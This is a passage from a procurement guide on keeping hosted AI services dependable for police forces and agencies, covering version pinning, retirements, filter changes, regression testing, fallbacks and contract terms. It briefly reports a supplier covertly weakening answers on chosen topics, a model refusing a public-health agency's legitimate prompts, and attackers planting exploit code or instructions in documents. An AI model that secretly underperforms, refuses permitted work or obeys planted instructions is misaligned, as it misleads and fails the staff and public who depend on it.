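6. **Compare the results with the supplier's log.** If the buyer measured six hours of failures and the supplier reported two, its figures for earlier months probably need a similar correction.

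A 30-day trial can rule a supplier out but can't prove that it meets a strict requirement. Failures come in clusters, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of separate outages rather than the 43,200 requests sent. If there are no outages in 30 days, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident only that they happen less than once every ten days on average. If each outage takes four hours to repair, availability could still be as low as 98.4 per cent (240 ÷ 244). The buyer therefore also needs a year of the supplier's incident records, adjusted for what the trial revealed about how the supplier counts outages.

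If no bidder meets the requirement for a tier 1 or tier 2 use, the buyer has to add a fallback that can start within the maximum tolerable downtime, or leave the task with staff. It shouldn't relax the requirement to match the best bid, because the maximum tolerable downtime depends on the work, which hasn't changed.

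## Detecting changes in a model's behaviour while the service stays up

A service can meet its uptime requirement every month and still do the job worse than when the buyer tested it. If a police force's model starts omitting one in ten witnesses from its case summaries, nobody will notice unless they compare the summaries with the witness statements.

### New versions under an old name

Software usually requests a model by name, and the supplier may decide which version that name refers to. Google Cloud offers "auto-updated aliases", names that switch to a new stable version as soon as Google releases one. The customer's software then uses a different model even though the customer has changed nothing.

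Microsoft makes a similar switch when it retires a model version. On 31 March 2026, it retired two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its Azure cloud and moved customers' standard deployments to GPT-5.1. A deployment is a customer's named connection to a model, so customers' software kept sending requests to the same place. In Azure Government, Microsoft moved customers from the older of those versions to GPT-4.1, wherever it had a matching service. An agency moved to GPT-4.1 would have tested the wrong model if it had prepared by testing GPT-5.1 in the commercial cloud.

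Version pinning, a promise or setting that keeps the buyer on one version, prevents such switches for a time. An Azure customer with a standard deployment can choose to upgrade when Microsoft sets a new default, only when the current version retires, or never. If the customer chooses never, the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Choosing never is better for a task where an unnoticed wrong answer would do more harm than an outage. Deployments with reserved capacity, which Azure calls provisioned throughput, don't upgrade automatically, so buyers have to move them to a new version before the retirement date.

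### Retirements and the time approval takes

A model's retirement is easy to notice because requests to the old version fail. It is harder to have a tested replacement ready in time. The table gives the notice periods in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, AWS's *Model lifecycle* (for Amazon Bedrock) and the policies of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

| Service | Minimum notice of retirement | What to check |
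|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own platform | 60 days | Amazon and Google set their own dates for the Claude services they operate |
| OpenAI's API | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance concerns can shorten the notice |
| Microsoft Azure | Date usually set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Microsoft grants no extensions |
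| Azure Government | Same date as the commercial cloud, with the same 60-day reminder | The replacement may be available to test there for only about 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | During the notice period, customers may lose access after 15 days without use |
| Google Cloud, as of May 2026 | None stated | Google announces the date after releasing the next stable version |

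Suppliers often give only the minimum notice before withdrawing a model. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and withdrew it on 30 November. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5, but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which it will shut down on 14 January 2027. A customer complained on OpenAI's community forum that this was "without required notice". Staff who use an app may get even less warning. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, but keep it available to customers' own software.

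Retirement dates can also differ by platform. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one Google page gave an October 2026 date for a model when another listed no announced date. The buyer should record the date for the exact platform it uses.

These periods are short compared with accreditation, the formal approval of a system for a particular use. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its facility clearance, as long as a model stays on Azure. That clearance covers the company and does not lapse when the model changes, but a system built on the model may need its approval reopened. Approval times vary widely between authorities, so the buyer should ask its own. Suppose a model reaches Azure Government six months after its commercial launch and approval takes nine months. The buyer then has three months of use before the model retires. If it waits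 to test the replacement in Azure Government, it may have only 30 days to repeat the nine-month process.

Longer notice is worth negotiating in the contract, but the buyer can also ask its accrediting authority to approve a procedure for changing models. The authority agrees the test set, the pass mark and the limits of the change beforehand, and a new version that passes the test and stays within the limits needs only a short review. The US Food and Drug Administration already allows something similar for medical devices that contain AI, through a "predetermined change control plan".

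### Faults that lower quality

Answers can also get worse even when the model version stays the same. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its answers, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its machines increased that share, which reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. A customer whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

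The second fault, introduced on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The third arose when Anthropic tried to fix an older problem by rewriting the code that chooses each next word and removing a temporary patch from December 2024. The patch had been hiding a compiler defect. Without it, the software sometimes discarded the most likely word, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

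The effects of these faults also depended on how a buyer accessed the model. At its peak, the first fault affected 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004 per cent on Google's cloud, and the second affected neither platform. A buyer on Bedrock could therefore have read alarming reports about Claude while its own service was almost unaffected.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine. Anthropic's status-page record, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began, although Anthropic was still rolling out one fix on Bedrock.

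Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or the time of day. Customers can't inspect its servers to confirm this, but they can run the same test at busy and quiet hours and compare the scores.

### Changed filters and weaker substitutes

Safety filters are separate from the model's weights, so a supplier can change them without changing the model's name. Anthropic did this at least twice in the two months after it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 1 July, after the export controls ended, it added a filter that caused more harmless coding requests to be flagged. In August it loosened a different filter, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this update cut biology-related interventions by about 85 per cent.

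The August update reached Anthropic's own platform first and was due to reach the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. For a time, the same model name could therefore give different results on different platforms. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions. Most buyers will welcome a looser filter, but a buyer that relies on the filter to protect a public chatbot should test it again.

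When Fable 5's filters block a request, a weaker model may answer instead. At launch the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said these switches happened in under 5 per cent of sessions on average. The rate will be much higher for a team that works on the affected topics. Anthropic tells users to expect frequent switches even for routine cybersecurity work, and lists toxicology among the biology topics that can still trigger them. The filters check files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's message, so a toxicology report in a suspicious-death file might trigger a switch when the officer has asked only for a timeline. Somebody could also trigger a switch deliberately by planting exploit code in a document that the police are likely to seize.

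In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until they change it back. Customers whose own software calls the model have to turn switching on. If they don't, a blocked request returns code 200, which means success, and a separate field marks it as refused. Software that checks only the code might file an empty summary.

Anthropic engineers Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) point out in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that performance figures will be wrong if the customer's software logs the model it requested. The software should instead read the usage record, which lists each model that handled the request. The record also covers later answers in a conversation, which can go straight to the weaker model without the usual marker.

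Fable 5 also launched with a restriction that would not have shown up in any record. For some requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic deliberately made the answers less useful without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the restriction visible. Few police forces or utilities would have sent such requests, but the case shows that a supplier can deliberately give worse answers on chosen topics. A customer could have detected this restriction only by scoring answers to requests about building advanced AI.

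### Refusals

A model may also refuse because its developer trained it to, even if no filter blocks the prompt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that Claude would not answer some of its prompts. The agency was using the general commercial model instead of one adapted for government. The court record does not describe the prompts, but a public health agency has good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens, and a model built for the public can't easily distinguish the agency's staff from other users.

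According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government so that the CDC could use the model in a way that suited its mission. Nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The fix was not immediate, since Anthropic described the problem as "almost resolved" in an email from the contract talks that began that December. Before awarding a contract, a buyer should test the model for refusals on its most sensitive legitimate work and ask the supplier how long an adjustment takes. Refusals can also come from a usage policy, which the buyer will have compared with its intended uses during the exclusion check.

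### Building a regression test

A regression test is a fixed set of cases that the buyer runs on each new model version to see whether performance has fallen. The Pentagon's testing of new Claude Gov models is a good example to copy. The testers use prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of humans. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

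The best test cases come from the buyer's own finished work. A tender trial should use invented notes, but once the service has approval to handle case data, the buyer can use closed cases with the names changed. The set should include poor recordings, long files, every language the staff deal with, and legitimate material that a filter might block, such as records of drug seizures or malware logs. Two experienced people should agree on the correct answer to each case. The buyer should keep the set private, since a model trained on the answers will score too well.

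The buyer should set the pass criteria before seeing any results, because staff who are keen on a new model may otherwise convince themselves that a lower standard is enough. The criteria need to include a minimum overall score, a limit on how far a new version may score below the current one, and a short list of errors that fail the version outright, such as leaving a weapon out of an emergency-call summary.

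A model's test scores vary by chance even when the model has not changed. Buyers used to reduce this variation by lowering the model's temperature, a setting for the randomness in its choice of words. Anthropic removed the setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface, and its newer models had already stopped accepting changes to it. The buyer should therefore test the current model twice at the start to see how much the score varies.

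| When | What to run | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | Log the model that answered, any refusal, and the answer's length and alphabet | Switches to a weaker model, refusals, garbled text |
| Every day | 50 cases, including topics that filters might block | A newly blocked topic or a collapse in quality |
| Every month | The full set | A smaller decline |
| Before a new version goes live | The full set, on the platform and in the region the buyer will use | Differences between the versions |

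For each test run, the buyer should record the date, the exact model version, the platform, the standing instructions, the raw answers and the scores. These records give an accrediting authority evidence for its decision and help a prosecutor who has to explain, two years later, how a summary was produced. The buyer should keep them on its own systems because a supplier can withdraw its testing tools. OpenAI, for example, made its testing tool read-only in 2026 and set 30 November as its shutdown date.

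### How many cases are enough

Suppose the current version gets 95 per cent of summaries right, and the buyer wants to know whether a new one has fallen to 92 per cent, which would mean 80 summaries with errors in every 1,000 instead of 50. The buyer accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5 per cent test with 80 per cent power.

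cases per version = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.92 × 0.08) ÷ (0.95 − 0.92)² ≈ 830

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall. The middle term measures how much the scores vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. If the old version makes 42 errors in 830 cases, the new one fails the test if it makes 58 or more in the same number of cases.

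Fifty cases may be enough for a rough comparison between a leading model and a small self-hosted one, but a check of that size detects a fall of three percentage points only about 15 per cent of the time. The buyer would expect two or three errors from the old version and four from the new, a difference that often arises by chance. The score would have to drop to about 79 per cent for the check to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change.

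Running the same cases on both versions can reduce the number needed, because only cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is better. Suppose only the old version is right in 5 per cent of all cases, and only the new one in 2 per cent. A test for paired results, such as McNemar's, then needs about 480 cases. The buyer can't know beforehand how often the results will differ, so it is safer to plan for 830.

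Marking takes the most time, about 69 hours for 830 cases at five minutes each. Software can mark answers that are either right or wrong, such as dates and number plates. For summaries, a second model can mark first while staff check a sample, but the buyer has to keep that model on a fixed version too, or a change in the marker may look like a change in the service.

A monthly test at the 5 per cent significance level has up to a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of raising at least one false alarm in a year when the model has not changed. After a failed run, staff should repeat the test on fresh cases before accusing the supplier.

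Even a large test set would have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 faults. A fault in 0.8 per cent of requests would have lowered a score of 95 per cent to about 94.2, even if every affected answer had been wrong. Detecting that drop takes about 11,000 test cases per run. Logs of live requests and reports from staff are more likely to reveal such a fault, so staff need a quick way to flag bad answers, and one person should read the flags every week. Regression tests will not find a hidden trigger either.

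### Whether to pin the version

If the model version is pinned so that its weights stay fixed, last month's test score is still evidence about this month's service, and an approval based on that score still applies to the model in use. Pinning also lets staff learn how one model behaves, and lets the buyer schedule the move to a new version for a quiet week.

Pinning a model version prevents fewer changes in behaviour than buyers may assume. Serving faults and changed filters can still affect a pinned customer, because neither involves a new version. A police force's software vendor can also rewrite the standing instructions it gives the model without changing the model.

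The main drawback of pinning a model is that a security weakness in its weights, such as a tendency to obey instructions planted in a document, lasts until the buyer changes models. Microsoft does patch the software that runs a pinned model, but says these patches don't affect the answers. CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and GLM-5.2 less than a year apart and found a difference in their resistance to hijacking, which suggests that this drawback could soon matter. A newer version isn't always safer, though, so the buyer should repeat its security tests as well as its accuracy tests.

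For most uses in tiers 1 to 3, the buyer should pin the version but set its own date for replacing it, well before the supplier's retirement date. It can start testing the next version when it comes out, instead of waiting for a retirement notice, and move once that version passes. If a serious weakness in the pinned version becomes public, the buyer should restrict what the model can read and do until the replacement is ready. Tier 4 uses can usually follow the supplier's updates, because the worst likely result is having to redo some work. A supplier may still retire a pinned version before its published date. Microsoft, for example, reserves the right to retire a model early, at short notice, over a security or compliance problem.

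## Planning a fallback that does not fail at the same time

A pinned, well-tested model still stops working when its supplier, its cloud or the buyer's own network fails. The buyer then needs a fallback that won't fail for the same reason and that staff can use to do the job. This may be another supplier, a self-hosted model, older software or staff working without AI.

### What each option protects against

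| Fallback | Fault at the supplier | Legal order | Supplier's refusal | Loss of the outside network | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second hosted supplier | Yes, unless both rely on the same company | Only if the order leaves the second supplier alone | Often, but compare the two usage policies | No | A second contract, with its own prompts, tests and approval |
| Same model through a second cloud | Faults in the first cloud, but not in the model | Not against an order aimed at the developer | No | No | Low: a second account and a shorter round of tests |
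| Self-hosted model | Yes | Nobody can withdraw the copy remotely, but a ban on using it still applies | Mostly, though the licence and any trained refusals remain | Yes, if the records it needs are on site too | Hardware, staff to run it, and weaker answers on hard tasks |
| Older software, such as keyword search or a statistical forecast | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes, if it runs on site | Upkeep of a product that does less |
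| Staff without AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with paper or local copies | More people, slower work and regular practice |

Running the same model on a second cloud is often the cheapest fallback because most of the prompts carry over. It can also help with quality faults, since the misrouting fault of 2025 barely affected Claude on Amazon's cloud. But it would not have helped in June 2026, when the US export order took Claude Fable 5 off every platform. A second American supplier would have kept working, though a wider order could stop both.

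The tier determines how ready the fallback has to be. A tier 1 use has a 15-minute limit, so its fallback has to be running already, with staff logged in. A tier 2 fallback can start from cold if somebody has tested it. For tiers 3 and 4, waiting out a fault is often cheapest, but a legal order can last for months, so even these uses need a named replacement.

Self-hosting introduces its own failures. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026), a study of 705 user-reported failures of open-source models, traces the main reliability problems to the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment, not to flaws in the models. Because the study covers only reported failures, it can't show how often self-hosted models fail. But it suggests that saved weights are a poor fallback until somebody has run them on the current drivers and operating system.

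### Three services down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at once, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called unusual. The table combines times from the companies' status pages and press reports.

| Service | Errors began (UTC) | Errors ended (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:25 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
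| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at SpaceXAI's computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error, fixed at 15:17; none for a later spell of errors |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) collected these explanations and found no public confirmation of a common cause. There is circumstantial evidence that the Claude and Grok outages were linked. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* had announced that the company would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), SpaceXAI did not name the compute partners affected by its outage, and Anthropic had not said whether Claude's outage was related. Anthropic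 also runs Claude on computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so losing one site would not necessarily stop the service, though it could overload the others. Whatever the cause, a buyer using Claude with Grok as a fallback could have lost both for more than two and a half hours.

ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that some users thought ChatGPT had been overloaded by people switching to it when Anthropic's and xAI's services failed. OpenAI's mention of a routing error counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Overload is still worth planning for, because a popular fallback will be busiest when everyone else needs it too.

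Other commentators blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Notebookcheck found no matching entry in Azure's incident history, and Amazon, Google and Cloudflare reported no outage either. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that separate failures at the same time do much the same harm as a shared one. That is true for users, but the cause still matters to a buyer choosing a fallback, because a shared data centre can fail again, whereas a coincidence may never recur.

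OpenAI's incident record listed parts of ChatGPT and Codex, so customers whose own software called OpenAI's models may have noticed nothing. A fallback consisting of a few staff subscriptions to a chat app could therefore fail when one built on the API would work.

### A network outage with a known cause

Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites. When it failed on 18 November 2025, the outage affected ChatGPT and reportedly Claude (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025), though neither model was at fault.

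Cloudflare (2025) traced the failure to a change in database permissions that caused a query to return duplicate rows. The duplicates doubled the size of a file used to spot automated traffic. The file then exceeded a fixed size limit in Cloudflare's software, which crashed on machines across the network. Failures began at about 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

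At first the network kept recovering and failing again, because every five minutes the system produced a new file that might be good or bad. A gateway that returns to the main service after one successful request would have kept switching back and forth. The gateway should wait until the main service has been stable for a set period, such as 30 minutes, before returning to it.

Cloudflare's login product failed as well, although people who had already logged in kept their access. If staff reach both AI services through the same login system, they can't log in to either when it fails. Many customers also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel to change how their traffic was handled. The buyer should be able to switch to the fallback without relying on the service that has failed.

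### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose that two suppliers are each available 99.5 per cent of the time, close to the figure Anthropic published for its API in September. Each is down for 0.5 per cent of the year's 8,760 hours, or 43.8 hours. If their failures are independent, the time when both are down is:

0.005 × 0.005 × 8,760 ≈ 0.22 hours, or 13 minutes a year

A common-cause failure is one fault that stops several supposedly separate services at once. To allow for it, reliability engineers divide each supplier's downtime into a shared part and a separate part. If a tenth is shared:

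shared: 0.1 × 0.005 × 8,760 = 4.38 hours
separate, overlapping by chance: (0.9 × 0.005)² × 8,760 ≈ 0.18 hours
total: about 4.6 hours a year

That is about 21 times the figure for independent suppliers. The next table repeats the calculation for other shared parts.

| Shared part of each supplier's downtime | Both down, per year | Availability of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 99.998% |
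| 1% | 39 minutes | 99.993% |
| 5% | 2.4 hours | 99.97% |
| 10% | 4.6 hours | 99.95% |
| 30% | 13.2 hours | 99.85% |

Tier 1 allows one hour of interruption a year, so the shared part would have to stay below about 2 per cent. Adding a third supplier with the same shared dependency would hardly help, because the 4.38 hours would remain. Removing the dependency, or adding a fallback without it, would help far more.

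The calculation also assumes that the switch to the fallback is instant. If the main service fails 30 times a year and each switch takes five minutes, users lose another two and a half hours a year. That fits within the tier 2 allowance, but it uses up the whole tier 1 allowance even if the suppliers have no dependencies in common.

### Estimating the shared part

The buyer can start by comparing the two services' dependency lists and marking every company or system that appears on both. It then estimates how many hours a year each shared item has been out of action. For example, a police force might lose two hours to its own internet connection, one to its login system and 1.4 to a network company that both suppliers use. That makes 4.4 hours, a tenth of the 43.8 hours of downtime in the example. The force can reduce most of this itself with a second internet line and a separate login for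 the fallback.

Ranganathan and colleagues found that about 20 per cent of the severe incidents they studied began in the infrastructure and about 4 per cent reached more than one endpoint. Where two suppliers rent from the same cloud company, a rough first guess is that between 4 and 20 per cent of severe incidents might affect both. The figures are shares of incidents, not of hours, and they come from one platform.

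The suppliers' incident logs provide a check on the estimate. In the 90 days to 4 September, claude.ai was down for about 778 minutes and ChatGPT for about 467, according to Notebookcheck. If the outages were independent, they would overlap for about three minutes on average. On the morning of 3 September, they overlapped for between 34 minutes, counting only OpenAI's routing error, and 93 minutes, counting everything until Claude recovered. That morning's overlap was 4 to 12 per cent of claude.ai's downtime for the whole period. The long-run figure is probably lower, since the period ends just after an unusual event, and the two companies don't count partial outages the same way.

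A record with no shared failures is also weak evidence. If two suppliers have had none in a year, the buyer can be 95 per cent confident only that shared failures average fewer than about three a year. Three failures of two hours each would total six hours, more than the 4.6 hours above.

Outsiders seldom have enough information to rule out shared dependencies between two AI services. Cen and colleagues' public data can show that two suppliers have both dealt with the same cloud company, but it omits private deals and can't show which data centre served a given customer at a given time. A supplier may also move traffic between sites without telling anyone. Incident notices are vague as well. On 28 August, Anthropic blamed a fault on "an upstream cloud provider" without naming it. Two services may also share a software library or chip driver that no list of companies would reveal.

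The buyer can ask both suppliers, in confidence, which cloud companies and regions serve its account and which would take over if those failed. If either supplier declines to answer, it is safer to assume a shared part of at least a tenth than none.

### Why a substitute model is not equivalent

A fallback model may perform worse on prompts written for the primary model. Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that small changes in a prompt's layout, such as its spacing and punctuation, could change one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. How well a layout worked on one model was only weakly correlated with how well it worked on another. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but the buyer should still rewrite and test its prompts for each model.

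Suppliers use different formats for requests, standing instructions and calls to connected tools. Embeddings from one model usually don't work with another, so a police force that uses them to search its case files may need a second index. A fine-tuned model has no direct counterpart at another supplier. The regression tests and accreditation apply only to the original model, and many defence systems can't lawfully switch to a standby that hasn't been tested and approved.

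A gateway that switches suppliers automatically doesn't remove these differences, and it can lose information. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 supplier failures mid-conversation. The second supplier's model recalled an earlier fact 99.2 per cent of the time when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, but almost never when it forwarded only the latest message.

Both researchers work for a company that sells such a gateway. The weak version is also easier to beat than most real products, since the researchers describe rival gateways as resending the original request, which often already contains the history. But their warning applies when the main supplier stores the conversation on its own servers, because the buyer then can't reach the history during an outage, so the buyer should keep its own copy.

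The gateway can also turn a brief fault into a long one. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes tests in which 100 programs met a momentary error and all retried at the same fixed interval. Together they kept exceeding the supplier's rate limit, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. The remedy is to wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay. The standby account also needs a rate limit high enough for the full workload, which a little-used account may not have.

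There is little good evidence on how much it costs to switch AI suppliers. In *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which has a stake in Anthropic, reported that 11 per cent of the organisations it surveyed had changed supplier in the past year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. High switching costs could explain why so few changed, but so could satisfaction with their existing supplier.

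A buyer can estimate its own preparation work in staff hours. Marking the 830-case regression test takes about 69 hours. If changes after the first run require a second, and engineers spend 60 hours on prompts and tools, preparing the standby takes roughly 200 hours before anyone applies for its approval. Much of this work recurs when the supplier retires the model. A buyer without a prepared standby has to do all of this work during the disruption. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which suggests that officials didn't expect a quick replacement.

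### How far local models lag

The strongest downloadable models were four to eight months behind the leading ones in the UK AISI and CAISI assessments of mid-2026. Running these downloadable models requires a server with several data-centre chips, which can cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. A police station or field headquarters is more likely to have one good workstation.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card matched the leading models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate relied on benchmarks, and Epoch AI warned that small models might do worse in real use. Notebookcheck says that local models such as Meta's free Muse Glimmer, which needs 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, don't match the large hosted ones.

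A local model that is a year behind may transcribe interviews almost as well but be unsuitable for analysing a large intelligence file. A local fallback can also do part of a job. If it can sort incoming reports by place and date but can't judge their reliability, staff can do that part. The buyer should write down this division of work beforehand, so that nobody in a hurry gives the smaller model the whole task.

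### Keeping staff able to work without AI

Staff are the only fallback that covers every column of the first table, but their skills may fade while the AI works well. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found signs of this at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. Doctors found at least one potentially precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of those they performed without it afterwards.

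The study compared 1,443 patients before and after the change and did not assign doctors at random, so a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall in detection. Even so, the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months. A continuity plan that used their old detection rate would have overestimated the fallback's rate by about a quarter.

New recruits may never learn the manual method in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial for Anthropic in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, against 67 per cent for those without one. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who let it do the work. The trial covered one short programming task,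 so it is only weak evidence about detectives or control-room engineers. It is still a good reason to have recruits learn the task by hand first.

For tier 1 and 2 uses, each person should work at least one shift a quarter without AI, including nights and weekends. That frequency is a starting point, and the buyer should shorten the interval if results get worse between drills. The supervisor times the work, has a colleague check a sample, and compares the results with a baseline from before the AI was introduced, or from the first drill if there is none. Staff will need forms, reference material and phone numbers they can reach without the network. A continuity plan stored only in Microsoft 365 could have been inaccessible during Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

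The drill should also measure the backlog. If 20 reports arrive each hour and five analysts can each read three an hour, 20 reports are waiting after four hours. The buyer then has to bring in two more analysts or decide which reports can wait. It is better to agree the order of priority before the outage.

### The switch-over exercise

A switch-over exercise tests the technology and the staff who use it together. It should use closed cases in a separate copy of the system, so that a failed fallback can't delay a real emergency.

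1. **Choose the event.** Vary it between exercises: a supplier fault, a refusal, a legal order, or the loss of the outside network. For a legal order, block the model on every cloud, not just the usual one.
2. **Block the main service without warning the shift.** Start the clock at that moment, not when somebody notices.
3. **Work on the first fallback.** Send requests at the rate expected on the busiest day, and include conversations that were already under way.
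4. **Block the first fallback too.** Staff continue by hand or with older software.
5. **Restore the main service.** Let it fail once more after ten minutes, to see whether the gateway returns too soon.

The buyer should fix the pass criteria beforehand. The values below are suggestions for a task in which the main service gets 5 per cent of cases wrong. Times run from when the main service stops, except in the third row, where they run from when the first fallback stops.

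| Measure | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm or staff detect the failure | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 120 minutes |
| First fallback produces usable work | 7 minutes | 60 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Staff produce usable work by hand after the first fallback stops | 8 minutes | 120 minutes | 960 minutes |
| Cases with any error, out of 200 on each fallback | 8% (16) | 8% (16) | 8% (16) |
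| Cases with a serious error, out of the same 200 | 0% | 0% | 1% (2) |
| Cases lost or entered twice | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For tier 1, the second and third rows add up to the full 15 minutes. With 200 cases, a fallback with a true error rate of 12 per cent would pass the test in the fourth row only about one time in twenty. Finding no serious errors in 200 cases shows only, with 95 per cent confidence, that they occur in fewer than about 1.5 per cent of cases. If one shift can't process 200 cases by hand, the buyer can combine the results of several exercises.

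A fallback that is too slow may pass the next exercise if the buyer keeps it running. If it makes too many errors, the buyer should take it out of the plan until it is fixed and retested. Until then, staff should go straight to manual working when the main model is unavailable. The buyer should repeat the exercise at least twice a year for tiers 1 and 2, and whenever the main model, the fallback or the gateway changes.

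## Writing the contract

A contract can make some failures less sudden by requiring the supplier to give notice, keep an old version running or return the buyer's data. The buyer should put these terms in the tender documents, because a supplier that has already won the contract has little reason to accept new ones. In Britain and the EU, procurement law also limits how much the parties can change a contract after it is awarded.

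### Ten terms and the usual replies

The periods in the table suit a tier 2 use. A buyer can relax them for tiers 3 and 4.

| Term | What to ask for | What large suppliers usually offer | If the supplier refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes and retirement | Six months' notice of retirement, 30 days' access to the successor alongside the old model, and notice of changed filters | Two to six months for most retirements; little or no notice of filter changes | Get approval in advance for a procedure to change models, and run regression cases daily |
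| Version pinning | A named version, fixed until the buyer approves the next | Pinning until the published retirement date | Use the service only where staff check every answer |
| Use and retention of data | No training on the buyer's data, and deletion by a set date | No training on business customers' data by default; logs kept for about 30 days | Remove names and case details first, or self-host |
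| Place of processing | Named countries for storage, processing and support staff | A region for storage, and sometimes for processing | Keep the most sensitive data out of the service |
| Government demands | Notice before disclosure where the law allows it, and a duty to challenge unfounded demands | Notice where the law allows it | Plan as if disclosure will happen without warning |
| Incident reporting | First notice within 24 hours, for faulty answers and uninstructed actions as well as breaches | Notice of personal data breaches; a status page for outages | Rely on the buyer's own monitoring, and budget for it |
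| Audit | The right to test the live service and read independent auditors' reports | Auditors' reports under a confidentiality agreement; rarely an inspection | Accept the reports if they cover the AI service itself |
| Permitted uses | Written confirmation of each intended use, valid for the whole contract | A usage policy that the supplier can amend | Buy the disputed use elsewhere |
| Continued supply in a dispute | No suspension without notice, unless the law or an active attack requires it | A right to suspend at once for a suspected breach of policy | Keep the fallback running, not just planned |
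| Help with exit | Export in open formats, and six months' further service at the current price | Self-service export, then deletion soon after the account closes | Export every month and test the copy |

The contract should prevail over the supplier's policies and online terms, including later versions. Otherwise, those terms could override the protections in the contract. Suppliers often change their online terms by posting a new version, which an officer may accept with a click at login.

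Standard contracts usually define an incident as a security breach, so a supplier has no duty to report that its model has begun leaving witnesses out of summaries, or that an agent has deleted records without instructions. The buyer should add both kinds of failure to the definition, and can use the US agencies' description of a "control incident" for the second. The 24-hour limit matches the deadline for the early warning that NIS2 requires from European operators, who will need facts from the supplier to write it.

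Written permission for a use doesn't stop a model from refusing requests it was trained to refuse. A police force's contract should therefore include its most sensitive legitimate cases in the acceptance test and set a maximum number of refusals. If the model exceeds that number, the supplier has to adjust its filters or offer another model before the force pays.

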